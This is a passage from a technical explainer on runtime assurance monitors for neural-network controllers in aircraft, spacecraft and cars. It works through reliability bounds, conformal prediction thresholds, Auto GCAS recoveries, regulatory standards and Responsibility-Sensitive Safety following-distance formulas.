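The two-channel bound assumes that nothing can defeat both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of a common flaw, such as a requirement that both development teams misunderstood:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C, which is also the limit recommended for claims about common faults in British nuclear systems. This value raises the bound in the example from 1 in 10 million to slightly more than 1 in 100,000, and improving either channel would hardly change it.

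Littlewood and Rushby regard a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 as essentially a common failure of the fuel control and the low-fuel warning. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. That computer issued the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. Both the fuel control and the warning failed because a computer that could not command the pumps was still counted as healthy.

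For a monitor that supervises a machine continuously, the corresponding formula uses rates:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F_A × p_B,

where F_A is the primary controller's failure rate and M is the failure rate of anything it shares with the monitor. Suppose a car's network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the governor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The second term is then one failure per million hours. If both use a distance sensor that gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, the total is 11 per million hours. Making the governor certainly perfect would reduce this by only 9 percent, while giving it a separate sensor could remove most of the risk.

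A perfect program can also enforce the wrong limit, such as a dry-road stopping distance on ice. Littlewood and Rushby treat such a mismatch as affecting reliability rather than perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next. This brings back the problem of dependent failures, since ice is likely to be difficult for the network too.

### Unnecessary interventions

A monitor adds risk when it acts unnecessarily. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The high rates were real because the aircraft was stalling. The monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

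Littlewood and Rushby therefore add two risks: the rate of missed dangers times the harm each can do, and the rate of unnecessary interventions times the harm each of those can do. If the car's governor makes one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 hours, and 1 in 100 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, the stops add 10 collisions per million hours. This is ten times the remaining risk from the network's dangerous commands in the example above.

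If a monitor's intervention can do serious harm, there must be very strong evidence that it will not intervene needlessly. For example, Littlewood and Rushby say this might require a probability of imperfection of 1 in a million. If the monitor only warns an operator, a much weaker claim may be enough.

### Can a learned monitor be perfect?

The two-channel argument improves the failure bound only if the monitor might have no dangerous flaw. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a machine-learning model could ever meet this condition in a real application, because failures are too easy to find. If the monitor is a neural network, p_B is therefore close to 1, and the bound is no better than the primary controller's own failure probability.

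A learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, as the filter for the block-pulling robot did, but evidence of its reliability has to be statistical. Bensalem and colleagues show that a classifier's expected error rate equals its probability of failure on demand if engineers weight each input by how often it occurs in service. Tests can estimate this rate, but only for one version of the network and one pattern of use.

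### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns any predictor's past errors into a margin with a known error rate. It makes no assumption about how the predictor works, so it suits an algorithm-agnostic design.

Suppose a neural network predicts a car's stopping margin throughout a drive. Engineers record 99 calibration drives and give each a score, the largest amount by which the network overestimated the margin on that drive. They take the 95th smallest score, say 1.8 metres. On the next drive, the chance that the network overestimates the margin by more than 1.8 metres at any point is at most 5 percent. A governor can allow for this by subtracting 1.8 metres from every prediction.

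For n calibration runs and an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The proof is short. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, which is 5 cases out of 100. The network's quality does not affect the proof, but a poor network gets a larger threshold, and the governor intervenes more often.

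The rank must not exceed the number of runs, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 runs. With 9,999 runs, the threshold is the largest score observed. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, and the governor would never let the network drive. The next table compares this minimum with the number of failure-free tests needed to support a direct claim about a failure probability.

| Claimed probability per run | Conformal calibration runs | Failure-free test runs for 95% confidence |
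|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | About 3 billion |

Conformal prediction needs a third as many runs because its guarantee is weaker. The guaranteed error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If the runs are independent, about 1 in 20 sets of 9,999 runs gives a threshold with a true error rate above 3 in 10,000.

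### What the average hides

The guarantee also averages over driving conditions. If one drive in ten is on a wet road, an overall error rate of 5 percent could mean 1 percent on dry roads and 41 percent on wet ones. Calibrating separately for wet roads would reveal this, but that requires enough drives on wet roads.

The proof also requires the data to be *exchangeable*, which means that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run does not depend on their order. Whole drives may meet this requirement if conditions stay the same, but a new season or a retrained network can violate it. Successive moments within a drive do not meet it, because each state of the car depends on the previous one.

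The governor can also invalidate the guarantee by changing how the car drives. If engineers calibrate the threshold on drives without a governor and then turn the governor on, the car brakes in different places and reaches different states. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) states this limit for its own safety filter. The filter's guarantee assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the data distribution, and it may no longer hold if the robot's interactions with others change that distribution substantially.

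*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates twice. It first uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch to a learned backup policy. It then runs the complete system, with switching, and calibrates again on the resulting trajectories. The second result covers the system as it will operate, but a team that retrains the primary controller would have to collect new trajectories.

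*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead calculates how far a policy update could shift the data in the worst case and makes the conformal margin large enough to cover that shift, so a guarantee can carry over from one policy version to the next. This is closer to what a learning system needs, although a large update would presumably require a large margin.

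### Thresholds that adapt in service

*Adaptive conformal inference* does without exchangeability by adjusting the threshold as the machine runs. It keeps a working error level α_t and updates it after each prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target, err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower α_t gives a more cautious threshold. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 successes to cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 1 in 20, even if conditions change.

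*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule in a filter called ACoFi. A neural network predicts how safe the machine will be after the primary controller's next action. One step later, the filter uses the new observation to calculate what the prediction should have been, and counts only overestimates of safety as errors. The filter switches to a learned backup policy when the prediction minus the current threshold is too low. In simulations of a car and a standard navigation task, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

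Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. After T steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting level. If α₁ is 0.05 and the other settings are as above, this equals 96/T. After 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second, the miss rate could be as high as 14.6 percent. The bound takes 16 minutes to come within one percentage point of the target.

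Misses can also come in clusters. Suppose a car drives uphill for about three minutes, and its margin is always larger than predicted. The filter records no misses, so α_t rises from 0.05 to 1 and the threshold falls to zero. If the road then turns downhill and every prediction is too optimistic, the filter makes about 100 misses in a row before its threshold rises enough to prevent them. At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 metres in that time. A miss doesn't always lead to a collision, but 200 metres is several times the car's stopping distance. A larger λ shortens the delay but makes the threshold less stable.

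The filter also compares the learned model's estimate only with a later estimate from the same model, not with the true state of the world. If the model mistakes a glass door for open space both times, the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues claim that the backup policy is the safest one the learned model can provide, but not that it is safe.

### Counting severity as well as frequency

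The standard update treats a near miss and a serious crash alike, because err_t is 1 in both cases. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace it with

L_t = err_t × (1 + βc),

where c is the severity of any constraint violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity matters. With β = 10 and the same target and speed as before, a prediction error without a violation still lowers the working level by 0.0095. An error with a violation of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.0595, about six times as much.

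This gives long-run bounds on the frequency and average cost of violations. Wu and colleagues report that both were substantially lower than with the standard method in all their experiments. Unlike ACoFi, their method requires the governor to measure the machine's true safety margin after each step.

The method still permits some violations by design. Wu and colleagues argue that a controller often cannot do better when its dynamics are unknown and changing. A limit of 5 percent at ten decisions a second allows 1,800 violations an hour, which might be acceptable for a robot that drifts slightly off its path but not for a car that must avoid pedestrians. The correction can also come too late, since a more cautious threshold cannot help a car already too close to an obstacle to stop.

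### Guarantees that hold at any moment

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) criticises online conformal filters because their guarantees hold only on average over time. It proposes tests based on *e-values* instead, which are running measures of the evidence against a claim. If the claim is true, an e-value's expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often engineers check it. An ordinary statistical test loses its stated error rate if engineers keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good.

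A simple e-value can test the claim that a machine fails on at least 1 percent of runs. It starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1/0.99 after each success, and drops to zero after a failure. It reaches 20 after 299 successes in a row, and engineers can then reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. Rejecting the claim that the machine fails on at least one run in a billion takes about 3 billion successes in a row.

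## How are these monitors used in aircraft and spacecraft?

Some governors in service on aircraft supervise a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when its pilot is about to fly into the ground, and the US Air Force has used it since 2014. Governors for neural networks follow the same design but have flown far less.

### The recovery of May 2016

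On 5 May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona was turning at more than 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity when he passed out. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The engine was in full afterburner, according to the caption of the cockpit video in Air Combat Command's *Point of recovery*.

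A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, told the student three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of more than 900 feet per second, it would have hit the ground in about three seconds.

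Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the student remembered starting the turn and then waking to the word "recover". He pulled back on the stick at once, but the automatic recovery had already begun. The warnings had been correct and on time, but he could not respond to them while unconscious.

### How it predicts the recovery

Auto GCAS uses the implicit approach described earlier, simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It compares the predicted path with stored terrain heights and performs the manoeuvre if the path touches the terrain. An F-16 rolls abruptly upright, then pulls about 5 g until it is clear.

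The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes an open-source version for other aircraft. Its prediction starts from the aircraft's position, airspeed, bank angle, vertical speed and weight, together with the wind and air density. Engineers build the model from recordings of the manoeuvre, which they fly many times in a simulator or a real aircraft. They hold back some recordings to check that the model also fits flights they did not use to build it.

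For each point on the predicted path, the software finds the highest ground within a circle whose radius is the uncertainty in position. It then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the sensors, the prediction and the map, and for the height lost while the computer reacts. If the path falls below the top of this buffer, the aircraft needs to recover.

A fighter can always pull up because its engine is powerful for its weight. Light aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly because they fly slowly. At 60 m/s and a bank of 45 degrees, a light aircraft turns in a radius of about 370 metres, while an F-16 at 200 m/s needs about 830 metres even at 5 g. The open-source version therefore predicts a straight pull-up and a climbing turn to each side. It waits until the terrain has blocked all three escapes, then flies the one that stayed open longest.

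### Why it waits until the last moment

The developers gave Auto GCAS three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot.

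The harder the recovery manoeuvre, the later the system can activate. In the earlier example of a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s, a hard pull lost 300 metres of height. A gentle pull with a quarter of the acceleration would lose about 1,200 metres, so the system would have to activate 900 metres higher, where the pilot might still be diving on purpose. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) draws on NASA's research for the rule that the system should pull about as hard as a pilot would. By the time such a system acts, a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so.

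LeClair and colleagues found in flight tests that certified autopilots in light aircraft, which generally command less than 2 g, may be able to avoid terrain if the software can choose among several escape paths. They flew an experimental system for 61.3 hours over 53 flights, some at only 500 feet above the ground. The system avoided the terrain when they recreated real accidents. They describe unnecessary activations as rare, but the sample is small. Even if there had been none in 61.3 hours, that would only rule out rates above about one in 20 hours, with 95 percent confidence. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

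The system has to detect when it should not intervene. For instance, it inhibits itself during a landing, when the aircraft is meant to fly towards the ground. It also inhibits itself if the aircraft's attitude sensors may be unreliable, since it might otherwise pull the aircraft down instead of up.

### How many pilots has it saved?

In the most recent count, from December 2026, the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the system's developers, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft on its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

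Counts of saves depend on what qualifies as a save. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin's developers were sure of only one. No one can test whether the pilot would have recovered unaided.

Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, so the case for the system doesn't depend on one or two disputed saves. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft.

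### What a supervised pilot shows about learned controllers

Auto GCAS works from the aircraft's motion and needs no model of the pilot, so engineers could replace the pilot with a neural network without changing the calculation. The F-16's record is therefore good evidence that a governor can protect an aircraft from an unverifiable primary controller without interfering with the controller's work.

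The record provides much less evidence that a governor would be safe if it had to intervene often. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that testing up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is at most about one in 560 recoveries, with 95 percent confidence. Pilots have needed a life-saving recovery about once a year across the whole fleet, so even that maximum rate would mean only one failure in several centuries. But if neural networks flew 100,000 hours a year and forced a recovery once every ten hours, the same rate would mean about 18 crashes a year.

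The "do no harm" rule also depends on a competent pilot. When Auto GCAS inhibits itself because of a faulty attitude sensor, the pilot is still flying the aircraft and may be able to use the horizon or another instrument. A neural network that relies on the same sensor would be flying on false data with its governor inhibited. A governor for a learned controller therefore needs independent sensors or a second fallback.

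Auto GCAS prevents only collisions with the ground. The Air Force relies on the pilot to avoid other accidents, such as hitting another aircraft or running out of fuel. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces NASA's research from ground avoidance on the F-16 to small drones and light aircraft, and then to run-time assurance with several monitors. A learned controller would need a similar set of monitors, and its designers would have to decide which one takes priority when two conflict.

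### A neural network that taxis an aircraft

Darren Cofer and his team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built a governor for an easier task, taxiing. The primary controller, from Boeing's Deep Taxi project, contained a neural network.

The usual evidence for flight software is of little use for neural networks. Under DO-178, the standard for airborne software, engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for a neural network, and check that their tests have exercised all the code. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) warns against relying on the second check. A network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a few images can exercise all of it without showing how the network will treat the next one.

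The team therefore placed the network inside a run-time assurance architecture. Several monitors of different designs checked the system's safety, so that one design error would not disable them all. If they found a problem, the system switched to a safe behaviour. An aircraft on the ground can simply stop, as a car can. The team also checked a formal model of the architecture and generated its most critical components from mathematical specifications.

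Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that when the network was given a simulated defect, the monitors intervened and the system stayed safe. The demonstration shows that the parts work together. But as with the deliberately damaged robot skills described earlier, a fault that researchers insert is usually easier to catch than one they have not thought of.

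Mathematical analysis can find some faults before a monitor has to catch them. Cofer (2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing neural network for avoiding other aircraft, using Marabou, a program that proves properties of networks. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found an unintended case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A governor might have prevented a collision, but only with a late and violent manoeuvre. Engineers who know about the fault beforehand can retrain the network.

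Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA airfield in California in May 2025. Engineers in a trailer typed taxi instructions from air traffic control and sent them to the aircraft, in a digital recreation of normal airport traffic. The crew confirmed each instruction, then either taxied by hand or let the system do it (Boeing, 2025). The human pilots were the last fallback. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the systems used machine learning and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took part to work out what regulators should require.

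### Formation flight on the X-62A

Flying close to another aircraft leaves less time to recover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the safety planning for a test in which a neural network flies as wingman to a human pilot. The test aircraft were the X-62A (a modified F-16) and a Learjet, both of which can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

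The governor has to keep the wingman from colliding with the leader. In a similar example from Hobbs and colleagues, the two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart. If the wingman is closing at 10 m/s and can reduce that speed by 2 m/s every second, it needs 25 metres to stop closing, so the governor has to act by the time the aircraft are 55 metres apart.

In this plan, a safety pilot aboard the wingman serves as a backup to the governor, watching its behaviour and able to take control at any time. Both pilots end the test if conditions differ from those foreseen. The team also planned to fly only in daylight and to try every scenario in simulation first. These precautions are sensible, but if the safety pilot takes over early, the team can't learn whether the governor would have worked.

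Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flights in which run-time assurance operated independently of an unassured autopilot. The assurance system assessed risk during the flight and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a remote pilot.

### Backup manoeuvres that cannot end in a stop

In flight, a backup manoeuvre has to be a motion that the machine can safely continue until someone decides what to do next.

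For an aeroplane, this can be a *loiter circle*. At speed v and bank angle φ, the radius is

r = v²/(g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drone flying at 50 m/s with a bank of 30 degrees needs a radius of about 440 metres. Its governor must therefore intervene while a circle of this size still fits into the permitted airspace. The circle holds its shape only relative to the air, however. Each turn takes 55 seconds, during which a wind of 10 m/s carries the drone 550 metres. The backup controller has to correct for the wind, or the circle soon leaves the region that the monitor approved. It also has to allow for fuel, since no aeroplane can circle forever.

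A spacecraft near a satellite can use a *safe orbit*, on which it circles the satellite without firing its thrusters. Let x be its height above the satellite, ẏ its speed relative to the satellite along the direction of orbital travel, and n the rate at which the satellite goes around the Earth, in radians per second. For a satellite on a circular orbit, the standard equations of relative motion give a closed path if

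ẏ = −2nx.

In low orbit, n is about 0.0011, so a spacecraft 100 metres directly above the satellite needs a backward speed of 0.22 m/s. With no other relative motion, it follows an ellipse that reaches 100 metres above and below the satellite and 200 metres ahead and behind. One circuit takes 95 minutes, and the spacecraft never comes closer than 100 metres. It stays on this path even if its computer fails, which an aeroplane cannot do.

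However, even a speed error of one millimetre per second shifts the ellipse by 17 metres per circuit. After about nine circuits, or 14 hours, the spacecraft would pass within 50 metres of the satellite. The ground team therefore still has to correct a safe orbit, but it has hours instead of seconds to do so.

Such an orbit suits inspecting satellites before repair, one of the first proposed uses of learned controllers in space. Researchers have trained neural networks for this task by reinforcement learning and added run-time assurance to keep them safe. Both the networks and the run-time assurance need testing, since one of the filters in the docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, described earlier, kept almost every agent from docking.

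### What ASTM F3269 adds

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the design into a standard practice called F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 version covers aircraft systems in general and uses the term run-time assurance in its title.

The standard covers "complex functions", which are too complicated for the usual methods of assurance. It describes how to bound their behaviour from outside with a monitor and a recovery function, which acts as the backup controller. This approach can supervise neural networks as well as elaborate conventional software. Cofer's taxiing demonstration followed the 2017 version of the standard.

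NASA had the 2021 version in mind when it designed the software used in LeClair and colleagues' flight tests. The software's core is meant to work on any aircraft, while a separate component, the coupler, contains whatever is specific to one type. This puts into practice the distinction drawn at the start between independence from the algorithm and independence from the machine. Moving the software to another aircraft still takes a new coupler and a new model of how that aircraft recovers.

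A manufacturer can propose the method in a standard of this kind, but it still has to show the regulator that its monitor, recovery function and sensors are good enough for the particular aircraft.

### How far regulators accept it

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on monitored learning systems |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Describes how to bound a complex function with run-time assurance |
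| EASA's guidance on AI | Concept papers, with guidance still in development | Sets out learning assurance, which covers data and training |
| The AI roadmap of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Published in 2024, with guidance still in development | Adapts existing safety principles to AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324, by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | In development | Will describe a development process for airborne AI |
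| MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria | In use | Hard to meet for neural networks, above all if they keep learning |

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still listed the SAE and EUROCAE standard as in development in November 2026. They argue that the civil aviation documents and the research literature still agree on one pattern: an independent monitor keeps a learned component within hard limits, and a human can override it. They are selling a system built on this pattern, so they may overstate the agreement, though they acknowledge that the sources do not amount to a single certification regime. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, also describes the FAA and EASA as still adapting their principles, and predicts that manufacturers will seek certification for narrow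 applications first.

EASA and the FAA have also studied a different approach, *learning assurance*, with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft. Learning assurance examines the network itself, through its requirements, training data, training process and tests. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the FAA flight-tested a network that finds runways in camera images from up to 5 kilometres away, and the project found learning assurance compatible with the FAA's framework. The approach is particularly relevant for this kind of network because a governor cannot easily tell whether a reported runway is really there.

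### Does a monitor lower the bar for the network?

Regulators demand stronger evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. If a governor responds to a potentially catastrophic network failure by putting the aircraft into a harmless loiter circle, the manufacturer can argue that the network needs less evidence. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major benefit, because the designers of the primary controller no longer have to follow standards that may not fit it.

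The formula from the previous section gives a plausible estimate of how much a governor can relax the requirement on the network. For an airliner, the network's rate of dangerous commands, multiplied by the probability that the governor is imperfect, has to stay below one in a billion per hour. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the network and governor share no sensors, the network may issue a dangerous command once in a million hours. This limit is a thousand times looser than the one the network would have to meet alone, but demonstrating it still takes about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous command.

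Safety requirements for monitors can be looser in light aircraft than in airliners. LeClair and colleagues give the fatal accident rate of American general aviation as 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours, nearly 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. A device that prevents many of these accidents could save lives even if it occasionally caused one. LeClair and colleagues therefore propose using the *risk ratio* that regulators already apply to systems that keep airliners apart. It compares the risk of a collision with and without the system. They still want activations that create a new danger to be much rarer than those that are only a nuisance, and they require a switch that lets the pilot disconnect the system. Their proposal is research for the FAA and not the agency's policy.

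This reasoning works for a device that assists a pilot, because the device prevents accidents that already happen without it. It is harder to apply to a neural network that replaces the pilot, because any accident the network causes would be a new one.

### Systems that keep learning in flight

Retraining even a frozen network complicates certification, and *Military & Aerospace Electronics* reports that researchers are still developing methods for certifying such updates. Learning in flight would make certification harder still, because the controller would change during the flight. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Gap* that complexity and continued learning make neural network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's criteria.

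They propose run-time assurance to get around this. Their governor is a barrier filter like those described earlier, and they give a structured argument linking the certification criteria to evidence about the whole system. The filter's proof covers every command, so the proof would still hold after an update in mid-flight.

Nobody can measure in advance how often a network that learns in flight will issue dangerous commands, because the future network does not exist yet, so a cautious regulator has to assume that the rate is high. If the network might issue one dangerous command an hour, the governor's probability of being imperfect could be no more than one in a billion to meet the limit for an airliner. Littlewood and Rushby regard 1 in 10,000 as about the best credible figure for a very simple design. A governor can therefore make in-flight learning safer, but it cannot by itself supply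 the evidence needed to meet that limit.

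## How are these monitors used in road vehicles?

A car has an easier fallback than an aircraft because it can stop. But a car that brakes whenever something might go wrong blocks traffic and risks being hit from behind. Its monitor therefore needs assumptions about how other drivers will react to the car, as well as a model of the car itself.

Many designs pair a complex planner, the primary controller, with a simple checker, the governor. The planner combines sensor data, maps and predictions about other road users to choose a path and a speed, and revises its choice several times a second. The checker tests each proposal against a few formulas, such as one for the distance to the car ahead, then passes it, limits the acceleration or applies the brakes. It needs only the positions and speeds of the vehicles involved and the limits on how they can move.

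### How far behind the next car?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a well-known set of formulas for such a checker, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and describe it as agnostic to how a car implements it.

The earlier braking example had a stationary obstacle. In traffic, the car ahead covers some distance while it brakes, which leaves more room for the car behind. RSS assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as b_max. During a response time ρ, the car behind may still accelerate at up to a_max, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. If v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car, the smallest safe gap is

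d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the gap must be

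10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

With assured braking of 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap falls to 22 metres. The next table adds two other assumptions about the car ahead and gives the estimated number of 5-metre cars that could pass along one lane in an hour.

| Assured braking of the rear car | Hardest braking by the car ahead | Smallest gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
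| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.0 m | 2,250 |
| 6 m/s² | Stops instantly | 47.0 m | 1,380 |

The choice of assured braking alone changes the lane's capacity by more than 1,000 cars an hour. But if a car keeps the 22-metre gap and can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). This collision does not contradict the proof, which covers only cars that brake as hard as the formula assumes.

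Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. Regulators would then decide how much risk to accept in exchange for traffic flow, which is more transparent than leaving manufacturers to make that decision in their source code.

### Which car has to give way?

RSS also covers cars that approach each other in the same lane. Both must be able to stop, and the car on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose both travel at 10 m/s and may accelerate as before, then the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the other at 6 m/s² or more. They need a gap of about 36 metres.

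When many vehicles are nearby, the checker calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the lowest. This is quick, and it avoids conflicts like the earlier one between an obstacle ahead and a lorry behind. Under RSS, the vehicle behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance, so a car never has to speed up to escape one approaching from behind.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* a collision, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. This is a weaker guarantee than ruling out all collisions, which a car cannot do when it is surrounded by others on a busy motorway. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other, using models that can also guide checks while a car is driving.

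On sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the bolder claim that their complete design could support a rate of one fatality per billion hours after validation on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Part of their argument is that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object, but such independence is hard to establish, as the heavy-rain example showed.

### Updating the model of the road

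A fixed value for assured braking is wrong whenever the road surface changes. *Sℒ1-Simplex* (2023) describes a governor that stores separate models of the car for surfaces such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. Its verified backup controller uses the model that fits the conditions and corrects for the remaining difference between predicted and actual motion. The backup controller takes over from the unverified one when the car leaves its safety envelope, which includes limits on wheel slip, or when the estimated model error grows too large.

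If no stored model fits, as in a sudden snow squall, the governor learns a new one from the latest sensor data. The learning runs in parallel with both controllers, so the backup doesn't have to wait for a model during an emergency. Each controller and model stays in use for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The design addresses a weakness of fixed limits, but it brings learning into the part of the system that is supposed to be verified. It also assumes that the sensors accurately detect the driving environment. If black ice looks like wet asphalt to the sensors, the governor could select the wrong model just before the car needs to brake.

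### A second opinion on obstacles

The checker also needs its own means of detecting obstacles, which can be much simpler than the planner's.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, point out that a car can avoid an object without knowing whether it is a lorry or a cow. It needs only the object's location, and whether it is low enough to hit. Their governor therefore uses a conventional algorithm on data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The algorithm compares neighbouring laser returns and treats a surface as an obstacle if it rises more steeply than a set angle, 10 degrees in their tests. Because this is plain geometry, they could prove a rule of the form

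y ≥ ax + b,

which says how tall an obstacle (y) must be for the algorithm to be certain of detecting it at distance x.

The primary controller in the tests was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which detects objects with neural networks. The governor checks its own list of obstacles for any that Apollo has missed, and brakes if the car could hit one of them within the time the car needs to stop.

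The guarantee holds only at speeds from which the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking of 7.5 m/s², a computer response time of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car (0.75 metres). The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The assumed response time is optimistic, since their own worst measurements for the two stages of the governor add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s, and adding a brake delay of 0.2 seconds would lower it to about 16 m/s.

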